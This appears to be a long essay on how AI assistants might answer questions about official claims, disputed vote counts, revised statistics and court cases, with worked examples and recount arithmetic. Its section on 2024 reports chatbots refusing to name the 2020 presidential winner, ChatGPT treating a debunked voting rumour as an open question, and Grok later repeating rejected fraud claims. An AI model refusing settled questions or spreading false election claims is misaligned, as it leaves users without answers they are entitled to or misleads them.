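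Linda Zagzebski argues in *Epistemic Authority* (2012) that a good authority's belief should replace one's own reasons instead of being weighed along with them. Jennifer Lackey objects, in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018), that people who have set aside all their own reasons have no way to notice when an authority is badly wrong. Lackey would have people treat experts as advisers, whose opinions count for a lot but can be outweighed.

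Lackey's view suits an assistant better, mainly because at least one of the four questions in the example can be distinguished from the other 19. After 1 December, anyone could see that the certificate of 23 November was one of the officials' mistakes, because the county had explained the error. An assistant that had fully replaced its own reasons with the certificate would have kept naming Schimmel until officials issued a new one.

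Officials also have the legal authority to decide official status, which is separate from how much they know. Whether a defendant has a conviction depends on the court's decision, so an assistant that tried to judge this for itself would have misunderstood the question.

Official figures are useful even to people who distrust them, because they let opponents argue from the same number. Supporters of both candidates in Ohio could dispute how the county had mislaid 2,567 ballots without first arguing about how many were mislaid. If each assistant produced its own estimate of the vote, users of different products might no longer share a figure.

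An assistant also has more reason than a newspaper to defer to officials, because copies of one model tend to repeat the same mistake in every conversation. When a newspaper misjudges a count, its rivals will probably judge it differently. Askell and colleagues suggest that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message, since its way of responding is more like a policy than an individual choice. A policy of announcing that certified results look wrong whenever they look wrong to the model could do a lot of damage before anyone traced the error.

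The number of people an assistant reaches is a weaker reason to defer to officials than it seems. An assistant that repeats an official position to millions of people also influences what they believe, and it lets whoever holds the office decide what that influence will be.

### The case against

Officials may be parties to the dispute. A police force has a stake in how it describes a shooting by one of its own officers, and video has sometimes contradicted such accounts. An election board defending its own count has a similar but smaller stake.

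Expert bodies can also be slow. On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) posted "FACT: COVID-19 is NOT airborne". That July, 239 scientists backed an appeal by Lidia Morawska and Donald Milton, *It Is Time to Address Airborne Transmission of COVID-19* (2020), which set out evidence that people could catch the virus from fine particles lingering in indoor air. Dyani Lewis's *Why the WHO took two years to say COVID is airborne* (2022) dates the WHO's first plain description of the virus as airborne to December 2021. An assistant that deferred throughout would have given people poor advice about ventilation for well over a year. Part of the WHO's mistake in March 2020 was overconfidence, and it could defensibly have said that there was little evidence of airborne spread so far.

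Governments sometimes interfere with official statistics. In *Online and Official Price Indexes* (2013), Alberto Cavallo collected prices from the website of a large supermarket in each of five Latin American countries between 2007 and 2011 and compared them with official inflation. Online and official inflation roughly agreed in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela. In Argentina, where the government had intervened in the statistics institute, online prices rose nearly three times as fast as the official index.

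In Cavallo's study, official inflation figures held up in four of five countries, including Venezuela, whose government few outsiders would have trusted in advance. Anyone who distrusted officials in general would have been wrong about those four. The exception was Argentina, where an independent measurement of inflation exposed the official figures.

Finally, officials may contradict one another. An assistant then can't defer to "the authorities" until somebody decides which ones, and an assistant that simply picks its own country's officials is making a political choice.

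### How much an official statement is worth

An assistant can treat an official's claim as evidence instead of adopting it or ignoring it. Under Bayes' rule, the assistant would multiply its initial odds that the claim is true by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance that the official would make the statement if the claim were true, divided by the chance that the official would make it if the claim were false.

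Suppose that a claim is as likely to be true as false, so the odds are 1 to 1. A disinterested official would assert it 90 per cent of the time if it were true and 10 per cent if it were false. The official's assertion therefore multiplies the odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9, making them 9 to 1, a probability of 90 per cent. An official with a stake in the matter would also assert the claim 90 per cent of the time if it were true, but 60 per cent if it were false. That official's assertion multiplies the odds by only 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, making them 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60 per cent.

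Both officials are equally likely to make the statement when it is true. What separates them is how often they would make it anyway.

| What happens | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Ratio | Probability, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A disinterested official asserts it | 90% | 10% | 9 | 90% |
| An interested official asserts it | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 60% |
| The interested official says nothing | 10% | 40% | 0.25 | 20% |
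| An official admits it, against their own interest | 50% | 1% | 50 | 98% |

The third row follows from the second. When an official would normally make a convenient claim but doesn't, the silence is some evidence against it. The figures in the last row are invented for a case like Lucas County's. Election boards don't always admit their errors, but they almost never announce one that didn't happen, so the notice of 1 December deserved more trust than the certificate it corrected.

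How likely the claim was beforehand matters as much as who made it. If other evidence had made the claim 10 per cent likely, the disinterested official's statement would raise that to only 50 per cent, and the interested official's to about 14 per cent.

Agreement among officials adds evidence only if they judge independently. If one interested official's word raises an even-odds claim to 60 per cent, and one disinterested official's raises it to 90, it takes six interested officials, each making up their own mind, to pass 90. If the other five repeat the first, the probability stays at 60. Alvin Goldman argues in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), an essay about how a layperson can choose between rival experts, that a follower who would agree with a leader whether the leader was right or wrong adds no evidence by agreeing. He also recommends checking the experts' arguments,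 credentials, interests and biases, and past record. An assistant with web search can investigate most of these, often faster than a person could.

The calculation's obvious weakness is that somebody has to supply the percentages. Raising the disinterested official's rate of false assertion from 10 to 20 per cent cuts the result from 90 per cent to 82, and nobody can measure such rates to within ten points for a particular ministry on a particular day. An assistant that quoted "60 per cent" to a user on this basis would be presenting a guess as a measurement. The useful part of the calculation is the question it is based on, which is whether this official would be saying the same thing if it weren't true.

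### Splitting the question

One attractive rule is for an assistant to defer to officials on official status but weigh the evidence itself on the underlying fact. On 2 December, an assistant following this rule would have said that Schimmel was the certified winner in Ohio but that Fournier had probably received more votes. These statements don't conflict, and a user who needs only one can ignore the other.

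The rule also fits most of the arguments above. Officials have the legal authority to decide status, and a common reference point also matters most for questions of status. Officials' self-interest and slowness mainly affect what they report about the world.

The rule has limits even in ordinary cases. Many users ask only "Who won?" and will take whichever half of the reply comes first as the assistant's answer. A correct report of official status can mislead by itself, as "inflation was 10 per cent, according to the statistics institute" would have done in Argentina. Where officials control nearly all the evidence, an assistant that weighs it independently is doing little more than judging the officials. Two recent controversies show how far the rule still applies when there is hardly any official status to defer to.

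### Weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) named no algorithms and withheld their methods. The companies had told the US government first. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Three days before the announcement, the National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to those standards. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a US briefing, confirmed that the discovery was new and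 valid and concerned algorithms now in use, but also saw no immediate threat.

Officials can decide whether a government may use a cipher, but their decision doesn't change how strong the cipher is. An assistant asked about its strength can't check the mathematics, because nobody has published it. The agencies' expertise here comes from access to evidence that others can't see, so the assistant can only consider who has seen that evidence and what reasons they have for speaking.

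The British agency made two claims that deserve different weights. It had little reason to confirm a flaw that didn't exist, since a false alarm would have put its own government's networks through an expensive change for nothing. Its confirmation is therefore like the word of the disinterested official in the table. But an agency might well say there was "no immediate threat" even if it were worried, to prevent panic and to avoid telling attackers where to look. That claim is closer to the word of the interested official, which raises a probability of 50 per cent only to 60 per cent.

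Outsiders don't know whether British mathematicians worked through the argument themselves or relied on the briefing, so they can't tell how far the British statement corroborates the American one. If the mathematicians relied on the briefing, the two statements are closer to one check than two.

The NSA's history supports both trust and suspicion. In the 1970s it was involved in changes to the Data Encryption Standard, then the main US cipher, and refused to explain them, so many cryptographers suspected sabotage. Academic work around 1990 suggested the opposite, and in 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the cipher's designers at IBM, confirmed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and Its Strength Against Attacks* that the design protected against an attack that wasn't publicly known at the time. Suspicion seems to have been right about a later standard, a random-number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG.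 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson showed in 2007 that whoever chose its constants could have built in a back door. In 2013 the press reported, based on leaked documents, that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards. The US standards institute then advised against using the generator and later withdrew it.

So officials' secret knowledge isn't by itself a reason to defer or to refuse to answer. In both episodes, independent mathematicians eventually gave the public an answer. An assistant asked about the 2026 weaknesses should say that outside researchers haven't yet had the chance to do the same.

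Two of the interested parties here also make popular assistants. Anthropic and OpenAI gain from looking capable and from looking responsible, and Claude or ChatGPT will be explaining their statement to a great many users. Askell and colleagues don't want Claude to privilege Anthropic's interests when it decides how to help people. At a minimum, Claude should attribute the claim to Anthropic and mention that Anthropic is its developer. A reasonable answer that day would have been:

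"Anthropic, which made me, and OpenAI say they have found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography. Britain's cybersecurity agency has confirmed the finding. All three say there is no immediate threat, but they haven't published the details, so outside experts can't check that claim. I suggest installing security updates as they arrive."

This answer defers to officials quite heavily on whether the weaknesses exist and less on how dangerous they are. Saying "Your data is safe" would have claimed more than the agencies did. Saying "The government is hiding a broken internet" would have treated secrecy as proof of the worst case, although Financial Times reporting, summarised by Bloomingbit in *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), had already suggested that one standard online finance relies on was not broken.

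### The origin of COVID-19

Many officials have commented on the origin of the COVID-19 pandemic, but none has the authority to settle it. The main hypotheses are that the virus passed to people from animals, perhaps at a market in the Chinese city of Wuhan, and that it escaped during research there.

US intelligence agencies have been divided throughout over the origin of COVID-19. In *Potential Links Between the Wuhan Institute of Virology and the Origin of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2023), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence reported that four agencies and the National Intelligence Council leaned towards natural exposure. The Federal Bureau of Investigation and the Department of Energy leaned towards a laboratory incident, for different reasons, while the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and one other agency couldn't decide. In January 2025 the CIA came to favour a research-related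 origin, with low confidence. It attributed the change to a fresh look at existing reporting, not new intelligence.

Intelligence agencies use "low confidence" as a technical term for judgments based on fragmentary, poorly corroborated or doubtful information. Saying "the CIA has concluded that COVID came from a lab" therefore omits the most important qualifier, the agency's low confidence. Low confidence also doesn't mean low probability, since an analyst can think a research accident more likely than not and still have little faith in the evidence for it.

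Counting agencies would be a poor way to decide, because they work for one government and share much of their material. In 2021 the Director's office attributed their disagreement largely to how they weighed intelligence reporting against scientific publications, so in Hall's terms they differ more as analysts than as databases. Some philosophers, including Adam Elga in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), argue that when equally able judges of the same evidence disagree, their views should get equal weight. If the agencies were the only experts, this would put an onlooker somewhere near the middle.

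In June 2025 a WHO advisory group concluded that the weight of the available evidence favoured COVID-19 having spread from animals, either directly from bats or through another species. But the group said it couldn't rule out a laboratory leak, because China hadn't supplied the records it was asked for, including genetic sequences from early patients and information about safety in Wuhan's laboratories. *The Origin and Implications of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024), a Global Catastrophic Risk Institute survey of 168 scientists, found an average estimate of 77 per cent for a natural origin and 21 per cent for a research accident. Many of those scientists have a professional interest in the answer, since proof of an accident would probably bring tighter limits on virus research.

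China's government has the strongest interest of all and controls most of the missing evidence. Its refusal to release the records is only a little like the silence in the third row of the table, because a secretive government might withhold laboratory files wherever the virus came from. China has also resisted the suggestion that the virus came from the wildlife trade.

In February 2021, Facebook deferred to the WHO and other health bodies on the origin of COVID-19 and began removing claims that the virus was man-made. It reversed the policy that May, as the US government opened a new review. The banned claim was narrower than "lab leak", since a natural virus can also escape from a laboratory. Nearly all the US agencies still thought in 2023 that the virus had not been engineered. Facebook may well have been right about that, but it was wrong to treat the question as closed when the investigation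 had barely begun.

The White House went to the other extreme in April 2025, when it replaced the government's COVID-19 information site with a page titled "Lab Leak: The True Origins of COVID-19". An assistant sold to a federal agency under the executive order couldn't adopt that title as its answer without contradicting the order. The order's truth-seeking principle requires it to admit uncertainty when information is incomplete or contradictory, and the information about the origins of COVID-19 is both.

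A good answer would report the disagreement and weigh it: "Nobody has established where the virus came from. Most published scientific evidence points to animals, and a WHO advisory group said in 2025 that the weight of evidence favoured an animal origin. The FBI, the CIA and the Department of Energy lean towards a research accident, though the CIA and the Department of Energy have low confidence in that view. China hasn't released records that could help settle the question." The first sentence alone would be accurate, but it would leave out nearly everything the user could learn, and Askell and colleagues could reasonably call it cowardice if the aim was to avoid an argument.

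### When the authority itself is in dispute

The advice to defer on official status depends on knowing which body has the authority. In Côte d'Ivoire's 2010 presidential election, two bodies declared different winners. On 2 December, the electoral commission announced that the challenger, Alassane Ouattara, had won the run-off with about 54 per cent of the vote. The Constitutional Council, led by an ally of President Laurent Gbagbo, ruled that the commission had missed its deadline. The next day the council cancelled the votes from seven northern departments, where Ouattara was strong, and proclaimed Gbagbo the winner with about 51 per cent. The United Nations, which had a formal role in certifying the election under the country's peace process, endorsed Ouattara.

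By domestic law the Council had the final word on results, so an assistant that took deference on status literally would have named Gbagbo. The Council's critics would have replied that it had forfeited its authority by using it to discard valid votes. Adding "but the evidence suggests that Ouattara got more votes" wouldn't have fixed the answer, because people disputed who was lawfully president as well as the count. Searle held that institutional facts depend on collective acceptance, and Flynn added that this acceptance often rests on beliefs about what is true. A body that openly sets the vote aside therefore removes the reason for accepting its declaration.

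An assistant can't settle a question like that by finding a higher official, but it can name each body, what it declared and the legal power it claimed. It can then treat the bodies' conduct as evidence about the underlying fact, including whether they published figures that others could check, whether they explained why they rejected particular votes, and whether the explanation fit the size of the change. The Ivorian commission announced a result from the full count, while the Council reached its own by throwing out the votes of whole departments. In Venezuela in 2024, the electoral council declared a winner without publishing the polling-station results. Neither council's declaration deserved the trust that Lucas County earned by explaining its error and recounting the ballots.

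## How should an assistant answer while a count is disputed?

In most disputed counts, as in Ohio's but not Côte d'Ivoire's, everyone agrees which officials are in charge. But the count passes through several stages before it is final, and different people can officially report on it at different stages. An assistant has to know which stage a race has reached before it can answer "Who won?"

### The stages of an American result

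The United States has no national body that collects and publishes election results. Thousands of local offices run the elections, and certification typically takes weeks. The Associated Press (AP) therefore collects totals from counties and declares winners (Sweedler, 2025, *How and why the AP declares winners on election night*). In a general election, it updates its vote counts as many as 21,000 times an hour.

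| Stage | What is happening | Who can speak for the result | What an assistant can say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial count | Local offices publish running totals | Officials for the totals, nobody for the winner | "Rivera leads by 1,200 votes as of 11 p.m." |
| News call | A news organisation concludes that nobody can catch the leader | That organisation, unofficially | "The AP has called the race for Rivera." |
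| Canvass | Officials check the totals and rule on doubtful ballots | The election board | "Rivera leads in the unofficial count, which officials are checking." |
| Recount | Officials count the ballots again | The board running the recount | "Rivera won the first count, and a recount is under way." |
| Certification | The county and then the state declare totals official | The county for its own votes, the state for the race | "The state has certified Rivera as the winner." |
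| Court contest | A judge hears a claim that the declared result is wrong | The court | "Rivera is the certified winner, and Cole is challenging the result in court." |

The order of the stages can vary, as in Ohio, and a court contest can outlast all the others. In Minnesota's 2008 US Senate race, Norm Coleman led Al Franken by 215 votes before the recount, and Franken led by 225 after it. The state board certified Franken's lead in January 2009, but Coleman's court challenge lasted until the end of June. In March 2009, the right answer was that Franken had won the certified recount and Coleman was contesting it.

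### When the AP calls a race

The AP calls a race only when it is certain that no trailing candidate can catch up. According to its *How we declare winners*, the AP doesn't make projections, name likely winners, or call a race because a candidate has claimed victory. It may take a concession into account, but candidates have withdrawn concessions.

The AP has two easily confused labels for uncalled races. WBUR's *How the AP calls election winners* (2024), which reprints the AP's explanation, defines a race as "too early to call" while officials are still counting regular ballots, whatever the margin. A race is "too close to call" when it has no clear winner and the only ballots left are late-arriving absentee ballots and provisional ballots, which officials set aside until they confirm that the voter was eligible. A race with a ten-vote margin and a third of its ballots uncounted is therefore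 too early to call, and an assistant that describes it as too close to call implies that the main count is over.

A week after Election Day in 2026, more than a dozen important races were still too early to call, according to PBS News' *More than a dozen key races remain too early to call* (2026).

The Associated Press may leave a race uncalled if the margin is under 0.5 percentage points. For state legislative races, it may do so on election night if the margin is under 2 points or 100 votes.

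The AP's rule on recounts has changed. In 2020, it would not call a race that was likely to go to a mandatory recount, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How the Associated Press determines election results* (2020). Where recounts were optional, it would not call a race with a margin of 0.5 points or less unless the trailing candidate conceded or ruled out a recount. By 2024, according to WBUR, it would call a race headed for a recount if the lead was too large for the recount to overturn.

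In Kentucky's 2019 election for governor, Andy Beshear led by 5,150 votes out of more than 1.4 million and declared victory. The AP treated the race as too close to call because it did not want to take sides in a disputed election. In Pennsylvania's 2024 US Senate race, however, the AP called the race for Dave McCormick although the margin was within recount range and an estimated 91,000 votes were outstanding (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). An assistant that had learned only the AP's older rule might tell users that the AP never calls a race before a recount.

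Past recounts support the newer rule. According to a November 2020 AP report in The Times of Israel, there had been at least 31 statewide recounts since 2000, and three changed the winner, overturning leads of 137, 215 and 261 votes. Three cases are too few to establish 261 votes as a safe limit, and the recount figures are little guide to other kinds of error. In Ohio, a county found a batch of missing ballots before the recount, and they moved the margin by 352 votes.

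In *How does AP call races?*, David Scott, the AP vice president who oversees its elections operation, says the AP holds itself to being right 100 per cent of the time. WBUR reports that its calls in recent general elections were more than 99.9 per cent accurate, and that it made two wrong calls in more than 2,500 contested primaries in 2024. Both were in state legislative races, and one happened because officials had reported incorrect totals, historically the main cause of wrong calls. But most of these races were presumably not close, so the average is a weaker guide to the AP's accuracy in the tight races that people ask about. The AP withdraws a wrong call and publishes a story about it, so an assistant should check for a withdrawal before repeating an old call.

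### What the trailing candidate needs

Suppose that Rivera leads Cole by 1,200 votes late on election night, and that officials still have to count 8,000 ballots marked for one of the two. To draw level, Cole must beat Rivera by 1,200 among those ballots. If Cole wins *x* of them, Rivera wins 8,000 − *x*, so:

*x* − (8,000 − *x*) = 1,200, which gives *x* = 4,600

If Cole trails by 1,200 votes with 8,000 ballots left to count, Cole needs 57.5 per cent of them to tie and one more vote to take the lead. In general, the share needed to tie is ½ + *L*/(2*R*), where *L* is the lead and *R* is the number of remaining ballots. If the lead is still 1,200 when 4,000 ballots remain, Cole needs 65 per cent. With 2,000 left, Cole needs 80 per cent, and with fewer than 1,200, Cole can't catch up.

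Whether 57.5 per cent is realistic depends on which ballots are left. If they are postal ballots, and Cole has won 55 per cent of the postal ballots counted so far, the same share of the rest would cut Rivera's lead by 800 votes, to 400. At 60 per cent, Cole would gain 1,600 votes on Rivera and win by 400. Sweedler notes that Democrats have been more likely than Republicans to vote by mail since 2020, so the order in which a state counts its ballots can make an early lead shrink or grow.

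Cole's chance of getting 4,600 of the remaining votes depends heavily on the assumptions. If each remaining ballot independently had a 55 per cent chance of going to Cole, the expected number would be 4,400, give or take about 45, and the chance of reaching 4,600 would be less than one in 100,000. But the main uncertainty is whether 55 per cent is the right share, because the remaining ballots may come from different towns or from people who voted later. If such estimates are typically off by 3 points, Cole has about a 20 per cent chance. An assistant that doesn't know how far late ballots tend to differ from early ones should give the share Cole needs and leave out the probability.

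The number of uncounted ballots is often an estimate too. According to Google, the share of votes counted in its search results comes from the AP, which estimates it from past turnout, advance voting and early returns. If 6,000 ballots remained instead of 8,000, Cole would need 60 per cent of them.

A 2026 North Carolina race shows how past results can mislead. On 5 November the Republican congresswoman Virginia Foxx trailed Chuck Hubbard by 99 votes. *Several N.C. Races Are Too Close to Call. How Do Recounts Work?* (Anderson, 2026) reported that provisional ballots had given Foxx a net gain of 230 votes over Hubbard in 2024, so a repeat would have put her ahead. But Foxx had won that election by 19 points, and its voters were a poor guide to 2026. When she asked for a recount on 17 November, Hubbard's lead had grown to just over 300 votes, according to *How Do Election Recounts Work* (Greene,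 2026).

The other Republican, Greg Murphy, declared victory on social media with a lead of 233 votes. State data showed as many as 2,996 provisional ballots still uncounted, according to Anderson. If all of them were valid votes for one of the two leading candidates, Murphy's opponent needed only 54 per cent of them to overtake him. An assistant should have reported Murphy's statement as a claim and given his lead and the number of uncounted ballots.

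### Three good answers

On election night, an assistant could answer a question about Rivera and Cole like this:

"There's no winner yet. Rivera leads Cole by 1,200 votes in the county's 11 p.m. count, with about 8,000 ballots left. Cole needs about 57.5 per cent of them to catch up. They are mostly postal ballots, and Cole has won about 55 per cent of those counted so far, so the lead will probably shrink. The AP hasn't called the race."

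The warning about the lead is useful because people often mistake an ordinary shift in the count for cheating. In past elections, politicians and social media users have falsely described late-arriving "ballot dumps" as signs of fraud, according to PBS News' *When will we know 2026 midterm election results?* (2026). Someone who has already read why the lead will probably shrink is less likely to be suspicious when it does.

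Suppose that Cole then wins 4,520 of the 8,000 ballots, or 56.5 per cent. Rivera's lead falls to 160, which is close enough for an automatic recount in this imaginary state. During the recount, a good answer would be:

"Rivera won the first full count by 160 votes, and officials are now recounting the ballots. They expect to finish on Friday. Recounts rarely change the winner, but a few have overturned leads of about this size, so the result isn't final."

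Recount rules vary by state, so the assistant has to look up the rules for the state in question. Greene reports that close margins trigger automatic recounts in 26 states and Washington, D.C., and that 41 states and D.C. allow candidates or others to request them. The most common automatic threshold is half a percentage point, but Alaska, Montana, South Dakota and Texas require a recount only after an exact tie, according to ABC News' *Don't count on a recount to change the winner in close elections*. While a recount is unfinished, the assistant has to compare each recounted precinct with the first count of the same precinct instead of relying on the running total, because the precincts recounted so far may favour one candidate.

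After certification, the assistant can answer briefly: "Rivera won by 151 votes. The state certified the result on 8 December, after a recount." If Cole has asked a court to review 40 ballots, the assistant can add that they are too few to change the winner, as Minnesota's 152 were. If the case concerned 400 ballots, the assistant should say that the court could still change the result.

### When a challenge deserves a mention

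An assistant could borrow a rule from *How we decide when to call an election*, by Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics. Ballotpedia adds a note that the outcome is pending once a candidate has officially requested a recount or someone has filed a lawsuit that could affect the outcome. Talk of doing either isn't enough. Under this rule, Ohio's District 44 would have had no such note on 5 December, because Schimmel hadn't filed a challenge. If a news outlet withdraws a call that Ballotpedia relied on, Ballotpedia withdraws its own.

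The rule is easy to apply because anyone can check whether a candidate has filed something. But it treats a hopeless lawsuit the same as a strong one, and the note stays until appeals end or both sides say they won't appeal. A losing candidate could therefore keep a result "pending" for months for little more than the cost of the paperwork. Donald Trump's campaign and its allies filed more than 60 lawsuits over the 2020 presidential election and lost nearly all of them. Recount requests can be weak too. Ashley Bell, a North Carolina Democrat, requested one in 2026 while more than 2,500 votes behind, nearly ten times the largest lead overturned in the AP's count of statewide recounts.

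An assistant could use Ballotpedia's test to decide whether to mention a challenge, and the number of disputed ballots to decide how prominently to mention it. A challenge that could change the winner belongs in the first sentence, and any other challenge belongs in the second or should be left out.

### What developers did in 2026

For the 2026 midterms, OpenAI and Google gave their assistants direct access to vote counts. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced that ChatGPT would show live AP counts for elections in the United States and Brazil after polls closed. It added that election officials "remain the authority on voting rules and certified results". Richardson's *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (2026) reports that Google put real-time AP results into the Gemini app and its search products, including AI Mode and AI Overviews.

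*How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude instead displayed banners warning that its information might be out of date and linking to TurboVote, a service of the nonprofit Democracy Works. TurboVote helps people register and vote but is of little use to someone asking who won, so Claude had to rely on web search for that question. Bernard found no clear election policy at xAI.

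Live counts prevent stale totals, but they don't show what stage a race has reached. The AP collects its numbers from local officials, so a live feed would presumably have repeated Lucas County's faulty total until the county corrected it. In its announcement, OpenAI promises vote counts but doesn't mention race calls. Ballotpedia notes that the AP gives its full list of calls only to paying partners, so an assistant without that access has to find the calls in news stories.

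Nobody appears to have published a test of how assistants described uncalled or recounted races in November 2026. States United's *AI and Elections* included questions about how officials count results, but not about who had won. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner analysed more than 150,000 answers in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, all from before the count. So we don't know whether the AP data led to better answers about races like Ohio's.

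### The refusals of 2024

Two years earlier, many developers preferred that their assistants not answer. Proof News' *What's Up With ChatGPT?* describes OpenAI's plan to send people who asked about results on 5 November 2024 to news sources or official state and local sites. Google's AI Overviews answered none of the election questions in Proof News' test. Microsoft's Copilot declined one, saying "I'm probably not the best resource for something so important".

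Redirecting people was reasonable on election night, when many models had no live data. Inside Telecom's *Musk’s Grok Chatbot Spreads US Election Results Misinformation* describes a test by the technology site TechCrunch in which ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined to name winners, while Grok answered that Trump had won Ohio and North Carolina. Inside Telecom called Grok's answers incorrect. Trump later won both states, so the answers were premature rather than false, but Grok had no way to verify them at the time.

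The policy worked badly for settled questions. Some chatbots refused even to say who had won the 2020 presidential election, as the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, noted in 2024. Copilot and Gemini were among them. By then Congress had counted the electoral votes, Joe Biden had been president for more than three years, and no official step remained. A filter that blocks questions because they are about elections will block questions about 2020 as well as questions about a race that is still being counted.

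Proof News found a similar error in ChatGPT's answers. On 4 and 5 November 2024, it put five false claims about voting to five AI products. Perplexity clearly rejected all five, Copilot and Meta AI rejected four each, and ChatGPT rejected none. Asked about a false claim that Haitian migrants were voting illegally in Georgia, ChatGPT answered that the claim "would require thorough investigation by election officials and law enforcement". This sounds cautious but presents a debunked rumour as an open question. Twenty-five responses are too few to rank the products.

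Pointing people to an official source can still improve a correct answer. Anthropic's *Testing and mitigating elections-related risks* (2024) describes how the company rewarded Claude during training for suggesting authoritative sources. In a test on European elections, Claude 3 Opus suggested them more often than the older Claude 2, an improvement Anthropic put at 10.4 per cent. After five state election chiefs complained about false ballot deadlines, Grok began placing a link to Vote.gov above its answers to election questions, according to Fortune (2024).

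Later, in November 2025, Grok told some X users that Trump had won the 2020 election and repeated fraud claims that courts and recounts had rejected, which was worse than refusing to answer.

### Venezuela's two results

In some elections, the declared result is the least reliable evidence. After Venezuela's presidential election on 28 July 2024, the electoral council declared that Nicolás Maduro had beaten Edmundo González by about 51 per cent to 44, but it never published results by polling station. The supreme court upheld Maduro's victory in August.

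Venezuela's voting machines print a tally sheet when the polls close, and witnesses from the parties can keep copies. The opposition collected copies from about four-fifths of the machines and posted scans online. The AP analysed sheets covering 79 per cent of machines and counted 6.89 million votes for González and 3.13 million for Maduro.

The arithmetic from the Rivera race shows how strong this evidence is. If the missing machines averaged as many votes as the others, they held about 2.7 million. Even if Maduro had won all of those, his total would have been about 5.8 million, more than a million short. The missing sheets couldn't have changed the winner, so the remaining question was whether the published ones were genuine. A United Nations panel examined a sample and found that the sheets had the security features of the originals. The council could have exposed a forgery by publishing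 its own figures for the same machines, but it didn't. It blamed a cyberattack for delays, but that excuse grew weaker as the months passed.

A good answer that autumn would have been: "The published evidence strongly indicates that Edmundo González won. Venezuela's electoral council declared Nicolás Maduro the winner and the supreme court upheld that, but the council hasn't released the detailed results. Tally sheets from about 80 per cent of voting machines give González roughly two-thirds of the vote." Someone who asked who would hold office needed to hear the official result first, because Maduro remained president.

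This distinction affected who won money on Polymarket, where people bet on future events. Its rules for bets on the election named official Venezuelan information as the main source but also accepted a consensus of credible reporting. The two pointed to different winners. Polymarket leaves disputed outcomes to a vote by holders of a digital token called UMA, and they chose González. People who had bet on Maduro lost, although the council had declared him the winner and he kept the presidency.

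A single market price on "Who will win?" combines a forecast of the vote with a forecast of what the council will declare. An assistant that quotes the price should therefore read the market's rules and tell the user which event settles the bet.

### Death tolls and revised statistics

When a death toll is disputed, an assistant should likewise give the range and say who counted, how, and as of what date. Hurricane Maria, which struck Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017, shows why the range alone isn't enough.

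| Deaths | Who counted | How | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | Puerto Rico's government | Deaths officially attributed to the storm | Up to December 2017 |
| 4,645 (793 to 8,498) | Researchers led from Harvard | A survey of 3,299 households, compared with the previous year's death rate | 20 September to 31 December 2017 |
| 2,975 (2,658 to 3,290) | George Washington University, for the government | Registered deaths compared with the number expected without the storm | September 2017 to February 2018 |

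Saying that "between 64 and 4,645 people died" would combine counts of different things. The first figure excluded many people who died because of power cuts and lack of medical care. The second was an estimate based on only 38 deaths in the surveyed households, so its range was very wide. In August 2018 the government adopted 2,975 as the official toll. A good answer would lead with "about 3,000" and briefly explain why people still quote the other two figures.

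The counting body may also be a party to the conflict. Gaza's health ministry, part of the Hamas-run government, had recorded 37,877 deaths in the war with Israel by 30 June 2024. Israeli officials had questioned its figures as inflated. In a 2025 *Lancet* study, Zeina Jamaluddine and colleagues compared lists of the dead from hospitals, an online survey and social media obituaries, and estimated 64,260 deaths from traumatic injury over the same period, with a range of 55,298 to 78,525.

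The study's method, capture–recapture, uses the overlap between lists to estimate how many people are on none of them. Suppose one list has 600 names, another has 500, and 300 names are on both. The second list includes half of the people on the first. If it also includes half of everybody who died, the total is about 1,000, of whom 200 are on neither list. The simple version assumes that being on one list doesn't affect the chance of being on the other. That is doubtful in a war, but using three lists lets researchers partly correct for it. An assistant should give both figures and explain that the ministry counted recorded deaths while the study estimated unrecorded ones as well. It should add that neither total separates civilians from fighters.

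Official statistics can change for ordinary reasons, such as late data. On 3 July 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that the economy had added 147,000 jobs in June. It revised the figure to 14,000 on 1 August and to a loss of 13,000 on 5 September. The bureau revises every month's figure twice, because some employers send their data late, and then checks its totals against tax records once a year. President Trump dismissed the bureau's head on the day of the first revision and alleged, without evidence, that the numbers were rigged.

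An assistant could have prepared users for this in July by answering, "The first estimate is 147,000 new jobs in June, and the bureau will revise it in August and September." It could also have mentioned the margin of error, about 136,000 either way, which meant that even before the revisions the figure was consistent with almost no growth.

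## How should an assistant answer about a pending court case?

A court case also moves through stages, but unlike a vote count it can end without anyone establishing what happened. A court decides whether one side has proved its claim under particular rules. To answer accurately, an assistant needs to know which stage a case has reached and what a decision at that stage settles.

### Stages and verbs

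In a criminal case, the state accuses someone of a crime and can seek imprisonment. In a civil case, a person, company or government sues, usually for money or for an order to do or stop something.

| Stage | Criminal case | Civil case |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation | "Police have arrested Reed." | "The state is investigating Northfield." |
| Accusation | "Prosecutors have charged Reed with arson." | "The state has sued Northfield, alleging that it misled customers." |
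| Trial | "A witness testified that she saw Reed at the warehouse." | "Northfield's lawyers argued that customers knew the risks." |
| Judgment | "A jury convicted Reed" or "acquitted Reed." | "A jury found Northfield liable" or "not liable." |
| Appeal | "A jury convicted Reed, who is appealing." | "Northfield lost and is appealing." |
| After a successful appeal | "An appeal court quashed Reed's conviction." | "An appeal court reversed the judgment." |

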